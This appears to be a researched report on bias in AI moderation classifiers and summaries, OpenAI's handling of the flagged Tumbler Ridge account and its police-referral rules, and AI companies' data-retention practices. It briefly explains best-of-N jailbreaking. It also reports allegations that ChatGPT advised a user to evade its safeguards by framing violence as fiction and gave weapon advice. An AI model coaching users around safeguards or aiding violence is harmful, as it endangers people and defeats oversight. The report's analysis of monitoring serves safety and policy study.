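The researchers recruited 413 medical students and junior doctors at a large urban teaching hospital. Each read one of two notes about the same imaginary patient, a 28-year-old man in severe pain from sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder. The notes gave the same medical information in different words. The harsher note said he "refuses" his oxygen mask, while the other said he was "not tolerating" it. The harsher note also put his statement that his pain was "still a 10" in quotation marks, as if to doubt it, and mentioned that he had been hanging out with friends outside McDonald's.

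| Measure | Harsh note | Neutral note | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude towards the patient | 20.3 | 25.1 | 7 to 35, higher is more positive |
| Strength of pain treatment (doctors only) | 4.7 | 5.3 | 2 to 7, higher is stronger |

Attitudes differ by about 17% of the full scale, and treatment by about 12%. The patient in the first column gets weaker pain relief for the same illness, though neither difference is enormous. Many participants could point out the loaded phrases after making their judgements, so being able to spot biased wording does not seem to protect a reader from it.

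The trial was limited to an imaginary patient and participants from one hospital. The harsh note also differed from the other note in about 20 ways, some of them extra details rather than different words, so nobody can tell how much effect a single phrase would have.

The researchers built the harsh note from phrases in real medical records. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* found stigmatising language in 1 of 40 hospital admission notes, and more often in notes about Black patients than in those about white patients. People wrote those notes, so a model that summarises more fairly than a tired doctor would be an improvement, but a biased model can repeat its bias in millions of summaries.

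### Whose harmless messages get flagged

Classifiers can make some people look worse than they are by flagging their harmless messages more often. In 2019, researchers reported that models trained on popular hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Part of the problem came from the people who labelled the training data, who were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew its likely dialect.

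In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) recount that history and then test five open systems in eleven languages. They use harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as someone quoting an insult in order to condemn it, and hateful sentences that contain no slurs or swearing. The table shows selected results for the two largest guard models, which are designed to check AI conversations for safety.

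| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

These two models can barely tell harmful Hindi from harmless Hindi when people type it in Latin letters, as many do on a phone. Someone who looked only at false positives would miss this and conclude that the models treat Hindi speakers best. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, both models scored 0.54. In nine of the other languages they averaged 0.81, up from 0.65 for a much smaller model, so the gap between Hindi and those languages is wider with the better models.

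The test sentences were deliberately tricky, so error rates on ordinary messages would be far lower. Developers also built the guard models for a different task, judging requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, a company that sells safety systems, though they did not test its product.

#### Dialect

*How AI Fails* (2025), a small study for teaching, found a dialect bias similar to the one in the 2019 findings. A toxicity model wrongly flagged African American English more often than standard American English at every threshold except the extremes. A company that raises its threshold would therefore flag fewer people overall, but would still wrongly flag speakers of African American English disproportionately often.

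*Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the safety systems of image generators in five English dialects. One system, PromptGuard, blocked harmless prompts in African American English 23 percentage points more often than the same kind of prompt in standard English. Another, SLD, showed almost no gap, so the disparity is avoidable, at least in this setting.

Emotion labels have a similar problem. According to *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), the best models it tested wrongly labeled text as angry or disgusted more often when it was in African American English than in general American English. GPT-4o-mini also failed to detect joy about four times as often in African American English. That model is old now, but a company that uses a classifier to count frustrated users should check for this bias before concluding that some users are angrier than others.

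#### Identity

It is harder to tell whether classifiers react to who a sentence is about. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran three guard models on sentences from the web. All three flagged mentions of transgender people at least roughly one and a half times as often as mentions of cisgender people, and flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men.

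But the sentences differed from group to group, and an older filter had already flagged all of them. The largest gap was for Central Americans, where one guard model flagged 95.9% of the sentences that mentioned them. A simple list of sexual words matched 99.3% of those sentences, so the model was probably reacting more to the sexual vocabulary than to the nationality.

Two annotators would have kept 91.3% of the guard-flagged sentences in a sample of 500. That is not the share of flags that were wrong, because the annotators were deciding whether to remove text from a collection, and the sample was chosen to include many cases where the automated systems disagreed.

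*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) offers a better comparison because it keeps the sentence the same and changes only the group. With unmatched sentences, the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people, against at most 3.6% for any other group. With matched sentences, the excess shrank to 3.6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 7.8. Eight of the 13 wrongly flagged statements about Black people involved slurs that members of the group use among themselves.

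This is good evidence that much of the apparent bias against groups comes from the choice of test sentences. But if a user talks that way with friends, the classifier would still flag their harmless messages more often than other people's.

#### Topic

Some subjects attract false flags no matter who is asking, as Anthropic found with résumés and Dungeons & Dragons. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a test set with almost the same name as the model above, includes harmless legal text linked to the California Bar. Llama Guard 2 wrongly flagged about 90% of it, the newer Llama Guard 4 about 63%, and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail 11%. Several systems flagged none of it, but that result means little without their recall, because a system that never flags anything would also score zero.

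#### Moderation tools already in use

The closest evidence for ChatGPT is *Lost in Moderation* (2025), which sent over five million queries to five commercial services, including OpenAI's moderation tool. The services tended to over-flag harmless text about Black and LGBTQIA+ people. The false-positive rate of OpenAI's tool was 5.6% on one collection of text and 41.1% on another. The tests ran in 2024, so the current tool may perform differently.

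Even a modest gap in false-positive rates matters when dangerous conversations are rare. The imaginary classifier in the base-rate example had a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a precision of about 8%. If the rate were 0.2% for speakers of one dialect, and they were no more dangerous than anyone else, precision for them would fall to about 4%. Reviewers would open twice as many of these speakers' harmless conversations as they would at the 0.1% rate.

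### What carries over to chatbots

A social worker who reads a summary helps decide how much care one named person receives, whereas an analyst who reads a cluster name in a Clio research run can't do anything to an individual user. A misleading cluster name can still misinform the public, for instance if a newspaper reports that thousands of people asked for lethal doses when most of them were carers.

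A reviewer who reads a model's report on an account before opening the prompts is in a position much more like the doctors'. The trial gives a reason to worry that harsh wording could push a borderline case towards a ban. Unlike the doctors, who had only the note, the reviewer can also read the original conversation. But social workers also normally meet the person a summary describes, and Rickman thinks it would be optimistic to expect a meeting to entirely undo the effect of a biased summary.

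ChatGPT itself uses its safety summaries, and neither the trial nor Rickman's study shows how a model responds to a harshly worded note. The wording might influence a model less than it would a tired doctor, or the model might take every word literally.

The classifier studies apply more directly, because chatbot companies use similar tools. But many of the tests used short, isolated sentences, and a real chat usually contains more context. A classifier that processes the whole chat and uses that context well could detect that the user is quoting an insult or writing a novel.

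These studies show that models sometimes describe or flag people unfairly, and that unfair descriptions can change what professionals do. None of them measured harm to chatbot users from a label, such as losing an account because of a badly worded summary.

A company could test this with an experiment much like the medical trial. Trained reviewers would all judge the same set of artificial accounts, so the company wouldn't need any real user's conversations. Half of the reviewers would see a harsh summary of each account and the rest a neutral one, and the company would compare how many accounts each group would ban.

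### How well the remedies would work

In the example of 1,000 legal conversations, 30 contained a real mistake, and the forced question produced 1,000 reported faults. If Claude could answer "nothing notable", as Anthropic recommends, it might catch 90% of the real mistakes and wrongly criticise 5% of the good answers. It would then report 27 real faults and about 49 false ones. That is a large improvement, but nearly two-thirds of the reported faults would still be false. The option also doesn't fix the naming prompt.

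Neutral wording has the best experimental support, from the medical trial, but a model told to be neutral may become vague. Gemma's phrase "health complications" is polite but obscures a case of delirium. For the morphine conversation, "sought lethal dose information" is unfair, and "asked about a parent's medication" leaves out what a safety reviewer needs to know. "Asked how much morphine would be too much for their father" is specific and fair. Anthropic could ask for descriptions like this and still search for misuse by telling the model to report what the user asked without judging it.

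The trial gives some reason for caution about quoting the user as a safeguard. Some participants thought quoting the patient showed empathy, while others thought the quotation marks hinted that he was lying or poor. A model can also pick an unfair quotation. "How much would be too much?" looks alarming without the sentence before it about an 81-year-old father, so a report on one account should include the messages surrounding any quotation.

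Letting users correct a label would help most with plain errors, such as the invented suicidal thoughts in the social worker's case. It works only for labels that users can see, and some users would find reading them unpleasant. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* cites earlier research in which about 10% of patients who read their records felt judged or offended. Such reactions can also help reveal bad wording.

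A user can't see how the model would have described someone else. The woman whose summary mentioned "health complications" would have had no reason to object, because she would never have seen the man's version. Only the organisation running the model can find this kind of bias, by making the kind of comparison Rickman made. Rickman has published the code and suggests that regulators who care about fairness should require such measurements for care records.

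A chatbot company could run the same check on its own labels. It could take public conversations from WildChat, change the user's gender or rewrite the messages in another dialect, and compare the titles, summaries and flags. It would need a fairly large sample, because small ones produce gaps by chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a classifier had the same 10% error rate in ten languages, a test with 100 cases in each would still show an average gap of about 9 percentage points between the best and worst languages. They recommend about 200 cases per group to detect one group with an error rate 10 points higher than the rest, and about 800 per group to detect a difference of 5 points.

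## From an automated flag to the police: the Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, an automated system at OpenAI flagged the ChatGPT account of a 17-year-old from Tumbler Ridge, a mining town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia. Staff reviewed the account and the company banned it, but nobody told the police. On February 10, 2026, the user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at her former school, and then herself.

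The flag in this case pointed to someone who was dangerous, whereas misleading labels often make harmless people look dangerous. The argument since then has been about what OpenAI should have done with the flag.

### The flag, the review and the ban

OpenAI gave its fullest account in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, 16 days after the attack. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, writes that an automated system detected the account and sent it to human review. The reviewers had to decide whether the account broke the usage policy and whether to refer it to law enforcement. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it, because the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

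OpenAI has made only one label public, and it is a broad category. The company says it identified the account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). It considered contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), so staff presumably knew or guessed that the user was in Canada.

A Wall Street Journal report, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, adds that the user had described gun violence over several days. Lawsuits by British Columbia and by survivors make stronger claims. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) covers the province's suit, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) covers the survivors' suits.

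| Claim about June 2025 | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| An automated system flagged the account, people reviewed it, and OpenAI banned it | OpenAI |
| OpenAI considered a police referral and decided against it | OpenAI |
| About a dozen employees debated the referral | The Wall Street Journal |
| Safety staff recommended a referral, and Altman and other leaders overruled them | British Columbia's lawsuit, citing whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal |
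| OpenAI knew that the user was planning the attack | Survivors' lawsuits |

No court has tested the claims in the lawsuits. If staff only debated a referral and were split, the chats were probably ambiguous. If they recommended calling the police and leaders refused, the classifier and the human review both worked, and a better classifier would not have changed the decision.

Outsiders can't settle this because OpenAI has not released the chats. Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026) reports that British Columbia asked for them and OpenAI refused. Days after the province sued, the magazine Mother Jones described some alleged exchanges, including one in which ChatGPT advised the user to get around its safeguards by presenting violent content as fiction. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney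 general* (2026) notes that the Mother Jones article does not describe its sources.

### The second account

Van Rootselaar got around the ban by using a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. O'Leary writes that the company already had a system for catching banned users who come back, which means the system failed here. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet policy clinic, writes that she used "various accounts", but OpenAI mentions only the banned account and the second one in its letter.

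This failure may matter as much as the decision not to call the police. US prosecutors have charged an American man with conspiracy and allege that he and Van Rootselaar discussed preparations on Discord from November 2025, five months after the ban, until the day of the attack. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) relays a media report that ChatGPT also gave her advice on weapon accessories and engaged in violent fantasies in the months before the shooting.

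If that report is right, some of the most alarming chats probably took place on the second account. OpenAI has not reported any flag on that account before the attack. This would be a failure of recall, meaning that the monitoring missed chats it should have flagged. A lower threshold for calling the police would not help with a conversation that no reviewer sees.

A ban without a referral to the police alerts the user that the company has noticed them, and the company can no longer see what they do next unless it recognises their new account. O'Leary promises to improve detection of returning users and to periodically review the thresholds that the automated systems use to flag potential violence.

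### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

OpenAI representatives met British Columbia officials on February 11, the day after the shooting, and did not mention the banned account. The next day, they asked the province for an RCMP contact. These details come from The Post Millennial, a partisan outlet, whose article *OpenAI failed to disclose Canadian trans shooter’s ChatGPT history* summarizes Globe and Mail reporting and refers to a statement from the province. The omission could be innocent, since OpenAI may not yet have matched the shooter's name to the account.

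The RCMP has confirmed that OpenAI "reached out to the RCMP after the incident", as quoted in MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). The public learned from the press about the 2025 flag about ten days after the attack.

In April, Altman apologised in a letter to the town, saying he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

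### The referral rule before and after the attack

OpenAI set out its rule in *Helping people when they need it most*, published in August 2025. This was before the shooting but about two months after the ban, so reviewers may not have applied exactly this rule in June. The company revised its criteria and described the new ones in O'Leary's letter and in its April 2026 statement on community safety.

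| | August 2025 | February and April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the case | A small team trained on the usage policies | Trained reviewers, then a deeper investigation of serious cases, with mental health and behavioural experts for difficult ones |
| Test for a referral | "Imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" | "Imminent and credible risk of harm to others" |
| Must the user mention a target, means and time? | Not stated | No |
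| If the test is met | OpenAI "may" refer the case | OpenAI notifies the police |
| Risk of suicide | No police referral, out of respect for privacy | Crisis resources for the user, and in some cases a notice to a parent; the statement mentions no police referral |

The word "imminent" is still there. The biggest change is that reviewers can now find an imminent risk even if the user has not named a victim or a date. The structured criteria they use are not public.

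O'Leary writes that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria "if it were discovered today". That is a significant admission, but everyone at OpenAI making that judgement now knows what the user went on to do. A fairer test would mix the June chats with those from 100 other accounts banned for violent content and give them all to reviewers who don't know the case. The new criteria would look sensible if the reviewers referred Van Rootselaar and three others. If they referred her and 60 others, catching her would have meant sending the police many conversations that probably led to nothing.

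The letter is also unclear about when the criteria changed. It says OpenAI brought in experts to refine them "several months ago", which would be before the attack. If the new criteria were already in force by February, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had banned earlier, but there is no sign that it did.

Solomon asked for something close to this in March. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that he wanted the company to reconsider whether each message it had flagged in the past year should go to the RCMP. The results would show how many more people the new rule affects, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any. The review would also intrude on users' privacy, because reviewers would have to reopen chats they had already dismissed as harmless.

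### The lawsuits and the political response

Victims' families filed seven lawsuits in April 2026, and survivors filed 30 more in September, according to The New York Times (2026). Eby blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

British Columbia filed its own suit against OpenAI in San Francisco on September 21. It wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the earlier claims. It argues that they should be heard in British Columbia because they involve the province's police, mental health care, firearms rules and schools. Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, replies that OpenAI decided in the United States not to report the account.

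The federal government threatened to legislate unless OpenAI changed its practices, and it reconvened an expert panel on online harms, according to The Logic. The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reports that Sharma asked Ottawa in September to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable. It is unclear whether any new law or public inquiry had followed by the end of November.

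### How many people OpenAI reports

OpenAI used to refer 15 to 30 cases a year to the police, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a short summary of another Wall Street Journal report. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals in the third quarter. At that pace it would make more than 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times as many as before. ChatGPT has gained many users since mid-2025, but not nearly enough to explain the increase.

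The new figure is hard to interpret. Rijo notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) that OpenAI gave no baseline, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) adds that the company gave no breakdown. Readers can't tell how many cases involved threats of murder, which countries they came from, or what the police found. OpenAI plans to publish regular reports from early 2027.

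OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests from governments for data in the first half of 2026. These are separate from referrals, in which OpenAI contacts the police on its own initiative.

Anthropic also made two police referrals about users within six weeks in 2026 and has published no threshold for making them, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026).

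### The case for a lower threshold, and against it

British Columbia's complaint argues for a lower threshold for contacting police: "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". This argument deserves to be taken seriously because police knew things that OpenAI presumably did not. They had visited the family's home several times because of Van Rootselaar's mental health, most recently in spring 2025, and had seized guns there at some point in the two years before the attack. An officer who knew this history might have been much more alarmed by chats that looked like fantasy to a reviewer.

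The same history also weakens the claim. A call to the police might have prevented the shooting, but nobody can prove it. The police already knew that a troubled teenager lived in that house, and they had returned the guns after their lawful owner asked for them. A report of violent chats might have led to another visit and the same result. If the planning began only in November, there may have been no plan for the police to find in June.

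A lower threshold would mostly harm innocent people. To use invented rates, if 120 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users were planning a killing and OpenAI wrongly reported one in a million of the rest, the police would receive about 1,200 reports on innocent people and at most 120 on real attackers. In the third quarter, OpenAI actually made about one referral for every 6 million weekly users, so its threshold must still be fairly high.

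A mistaken report can do much more harm than a mistaken flag. The user asking about their father's morphine could look like someone planning to poison him. If a reviewer referred the case to the police, officers might come to the sick man's home and question the person caring for him. Fear of being reported would also stop some people from telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, so ChatGPT could not try to calm them down or suggest help.

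According to Inshorts, some OpenAI employees pushed for more reports to the police, while the legal team defended users' privacy. When OpenAI disclosed its referral rule in August 2025, Al-Sibai wrote in Futurism that people were "incensed" that the company might call the police at all. Six months later, people complained that it had not called the police in the Tumbler Ridge case.

A step between a ban and a police report might help, such as asking a crisis team or mental health service to contact the user when OpenAI finds a chat worrying but the danger is not clearly imminent. This would still disclose private chats to a stranger, though a less frightening one than an armed officer. It would also depend on such a service being available, and a remote town of 2,400 people may not have one.

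### What the reviewers read

OpenAI's reviewers can read the conversation around a flagged message, but the company does not say whether they first see a score, a model's summary of the chat or the chat itself. At Anthropic, reviewers who check individual accounts for misuse start with a report written by a model.

The order matters most when reviewers are in a hurry. A classifier might give the same high score for violence to a crime novelist and to someone planning a shooting. A one-sentence summary such as "the user describes a shooting at a school" wouldn't distinguish them either, unless it recorded whether the school was real and whether the user had a gun. A reviewer has to read the chat to find that out. If several days of messages came to 50,000 words, reading them would take more than three hours at 250 words a minute.

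Few reviewers on OpenAI's overstretched team are likely to have that long. A former member, whom Pulitzer Center calls Sarah, felt as if she "read people's diaries for a living". The new criteria probably add to the work, because judging risk without a target, a weapon or a date requires reading much more of a person's private writing than searching for those three things does.

About a dozen people had time to debate the Tumbler Ridge case, so haste was probably not the problem. But the leaders who made the decision may not have read what the reviewers read. If they relied on a colleague's summary, its wording could have made the threat seem more or less serious. No public source describes what the leaders saw, though the lawsuits could reveal it if OpenAI has to hand over documents.

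### A referral that led to an arrest

In March 2026 a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He had noted the places she often went and described waiting for her in a car park with a gun. OpenAI detected the messages, reviewed them and reported him to the FBI, which passed the information to local investigators. He pleaded guilty and received eight years of probation, with two years of electronic monitoring, according to *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), a Korean report based partly on Futurism.

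As far as the public record shows, this was a much easier decision than the one in June 2025. The messages contained a target, a method and a deadline, so they would have met even a strict reading of the old rule.

The man told ChatGPT that he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, but his lawyer later said that he owned no guns. If the lawyer was right, even a reviewer who read every word could not have known that the statement was false, because it came from the user and not from a model's mistake. Police can find out whether someone owns a gun, which is a good reason to involve them when the rest of the evidence is strong.

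There appears to be no public case in which OpenAI reported a ChatGPT user to the police and the user turned out to be harmless. This is weak evidence that it never happens, because police rarely announce that they visited someone and found nothing, and the person may never learn that the tip came from OpenAI. If one in ten of the third quarter's referrals was mistaken, police looked into about 20 people over conversations that posed no danger. OpenAI could ask police forces what they found, use the answers to estimate the real share, and publish the totals.

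## How long conversations and their labels are kept

British Columbia asked OpenAI for the Tumbler Ridge chats and the company refused, which suggests that it still had them long after it banned the account. Old records are useful after a killing, but a company can also keep the private conversation of someone whom a classifier flagged by mistake. Anthropic can keep the classifier's score for years after it deletes the conversation.

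### Consumer chats at three companies

When a user deletes a chat with Claude, it disappears from their view immediately, and Anthropic removes it from its back-end storage within 30 days, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. OpenAI also normally removes deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days. Unlike these two companies, Google deletes Gemini chats automatically unless the user changes a setting. The Google column below is based on the company's 2025 privacy notice for Gemini, which it may have revised since.

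| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Until the user deletes it | Until the user deletes it | 18 months, or 3 or 36 months if the user prefers; users can also turn expiry off |
| Deleted chat | Normally up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Google starts removing it, but keeps any copy that human reviewers have read for up to 3 years |
| Flagged text | Longer than 30 days if security or the law requires it; no fixed limit | Up to 2 years | No separate period |
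| Safety scores | No published period | Up to 7 years if the chat was flagged | No published period |

Google disconnects reviewers' copies of chats from the user's account. This partly protects the user's identity, but it also means that deleting a chat doesn't delete the copy.

Anthropic also has exceptions. If a user allows training, Anthropic may keep a de-identified copy of the chat in its training systems for up to five years. Deleting the chat keeps it out of future training, but not out of training runs already in progress or finished models. Anthropic also keeps data associated with feedback for five years, so pressing thumbs-down on a poor answer about morphine may leave a record that long outlasts the chat.

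Other labels are kept for different periods, which the companies don't always publish. A saved memory can remain after the chat it came from is deleted, and OpenAI keeps its safety notes about users for an unspecified "limited time". Anthropic may keep anonymised or de-identified data for research longer than the original data, and this presumably includes cluster names and counts from Clio.

### A score that outlives its conversation

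In a 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic kept trust and safety classification scores for seven years "for all products", without limiting this to flagged conversations. The current consumer policy applies the seven-year period to chats or coding sessions that Anthropic's automated systems flag as violating the Usage Policy. It gives no period for scores on other chats, so those scores may not be deleted sooner.

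A flag from an automated system is enough. The policy sets no shorter period for chats that a human reviewer checks and finds nothing wrong with.

If a classifier wrongly flags the morphine conversation in March 2026 and the user deletes it the next day, Anthropic may keep the text until March 2028 and the score until March 2033. For the last five years, the company could have the high self-harm score but no way to check that the conversation was about an 81-year-old father.

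Many stored scores could outlast the conversations they describe. If Anthropic flagged the same number of chats every year, kept everything for the maximum time, and every user deleted their own copy, about 71% of the scores it held would belong to conversations that no longer exist. If the number of flags doubled every year instead, most scores would be recent and the share would fall to about 24%. Both figures are illustrations, since Anthropic doesn't publish how many scores it holds.

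There is a decent argument for deleting the text after two years but keeping the scores for seven. A score reveals much less than the text, so this is better for privacy than keeping both for seven years. It also lets the company recognise repeat offenders, who could otherwise wait two years and start afresh.

Inaccurate labels are harder to correct after the conversation's text is deleted. In the earlier base-rate example, a classifier flagged 1,090 conversations, about 1,000 of which were harmless. A reviewer can separate the 90 from the 1,000 by reading the text. Without it, all 1,090 people have the same kind of mark against them, unless someone recorded the outcome of a review.

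Users would also find it hard to contest an old score. They probably don't know it exists. Even if they exported the chat before deleting it, Anthropic could no longer compare their copy with the original. The classifier may also be gone, and without a record of its version and the threshold used at the time, a score of 0.8 from 2026 would be hard to interpret in 2032.

No source shows Anthropic using a five-year-old score against anyone, and a sensible reviewer would give such an old score little weight. Still, Anthropic could avoid much of the problem by deleting the scores for flags that a reviewer has dismissed and storing the reviewer's conclusion with the scores it keeps.

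### What zero data retention leaves behind

Some business customers have contracts for zero data retention of their prompts and responses. Anthropic still keeps "User Safety classifier results" under these agreements to enforce its Usage Policy. It gives no retention period for these results on the page that explains the agreements. A zero-retention customer is therefore in the same position from the first day as the morphine user in 2028, because the provider has a label but no text. The customer may have its own logs, though, and would then be in a much better position than the morphine user to object to the label.

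According to its developer documentation, OpenAI normally keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days. These logs can contain "customer content", such as prompts and responses, and metadata derived from it, such as classifier outputs. Zero data retention excludes customer content from the logs. Taken literally, this means the logs can still contain classifier outputs, but OpenAI does not say so explicitly.

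Both companies make exceptions to the promise about text. Anthropic may store content to comply with the law or combat misuse, and OpenAI keeps images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material so that people can review and report them.

### June 2026: the 30-day rule

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models. Anyone using Claude Fable 5 or the restricted Claude Mythos 5 had to let Anthropic, or the cloud provider they used to reach the model, keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. The terms for older models did not change. Nothing changed for consumers either, because Anthropic already stored their chats.

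Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives "best-of-N jailbreaking" as one reason for retaining data. An attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. If each version has a 1% chance, 300 versions have about a 95% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.99^300). A system that can look back over a month of requests can link all 300 attempts to one person, while a classifier that checks each request and keeps no record can only flag them separately.

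A 30-day window would also have covered the roughly three weeks in which the extortion group used a stolen Claude key. It would be less useful against someone who spread an attack over six months.

By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and each visit is recorded in a log the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

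Many customers still disliked the rule. Forrester warned clients in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) that it overrode their existing zero-retention agreements and that they could opt out only by avoiding the models. Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the models, according to Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026). *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests for AI, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions.

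In its August risk report, which Axios quoted, Anthropic predicted that customers used to zero retention would object. It also saw a danger to its business if competitors did not follow.

### August: Private Safety Processing

OpenAI did not follow. On August 19 it previewed Private Safety Processing in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The company accepted Anthropic's diagnosis that some misuse only shows up across several interactions, but proposed to look for it without letting its staff read them. The process works roughly like this:

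1. The customer's prompts and responses stay in storage that the customer controls. In a version that OpenAI was still developing, they sit on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.
2. Automated systems analyse related interactions together.
3. If they find a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only its category and severity.
4. OpenAI decides whether to take action against the customer.
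5. The customer can investigate using its own records, and can choose to share some of them with OpenAI to support an appeal.

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, asks about remote access and which security tools might detect it (The Next Web, *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*). Each question could be ordinary research, but together they may point to an attack.

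The labels may also point to a security consultant doing work a client has paid for. OpenAI would see something like "cyber attack, high severity" (an invented label) and could not open the conversation to find the client's name or the contract. The consultant's firm could quickly explain the work if OpenAI asked before cutting off its access.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* also objects that "our employees can't see it" differs from "our systems can't see it". To find a pattern in encrypted text, a program must first decrypt it, and the customer must trust that this program sends out only the category and severity.

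That trust can rest on more than promises. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, discusses protected hardware and remote attestation, a technique that lets an outsider verify which software a computer is running. Google uses protected hardware in its private analytics. Tetali also lists unsolved difficulties, including software updates, incidents and appeals. An update, for instance, changes the program whose behaviour the customer had checked.

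### September: Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

A day after OpenAI's preview, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would soften its rule. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on September 1, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. Anthropic says it worked out the design with more than 100 customers, including large US banks, so the work must have started well before August 19, though the timing suggests that competition with OpenAI may have sped it up.

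Automated systems need a rolling window of traffic to search, so the activity data is still kept for a period, although some headlines described Anthropic as dropping retention. The change is that the customer can hold the data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules, and flags go to the customer's staff.

According to Anthropic, these protections are each optional: storage in the customer's account, customer-managed keys and fully automated review. If a company turned on only the storage option, Anthropic's employees might still be able to review its data. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storing and moving the data.

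The customer also has to review the alerts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* tells security managers that the alert queue is "now yours to staff". If a customer received the 1,090 alerts from the base-rate example and spent ten minutes on each, it would need about 180 hours to find the 90 real ones. A bank has the staff to do that, but a small company might start closing alerts without reading them.

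### Who can check a false alarm

| | 30-day rule | Zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with every option on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the text | Anthropic or the cloud provider | The customer | The customer |
| Who can read flagged text | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer | The customer |
| What the AI company's staff learn | The contents, if a reviewer opens them | Category and severity | No need to see the contents; Anthropic does not describe what else reaches it |
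| Who acts on the flag | Anthropic | OpenAI, after an alert that the customer can investigate | The customer, at least at first |

Under the 30-day rule, the same organisation can read the text and decide what to do. That is bad for confidentiality, but it means a reviewer at Anthropic can notice that the supposed attacker is a consultant and close the case. Private Safety Processing separates the two jobs, so a customer who sees that an alert is false needs OpenAI to dismiss it, and OpenAI can't see for itself that the alert is false.

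Enterprise Frontier Safeguards gives the customer both jobs, at least for the first response. This works well when a thief is using the customer's stolen key, because the customer wants to catch the thief, but badly when the customer is misusing the model. Checking which customers are eligible should reduce that risk, and Anthropic would presumably still act if it learned of serious abuse. Its announcement does not describe what happens when a customer ignores a genuine alert.

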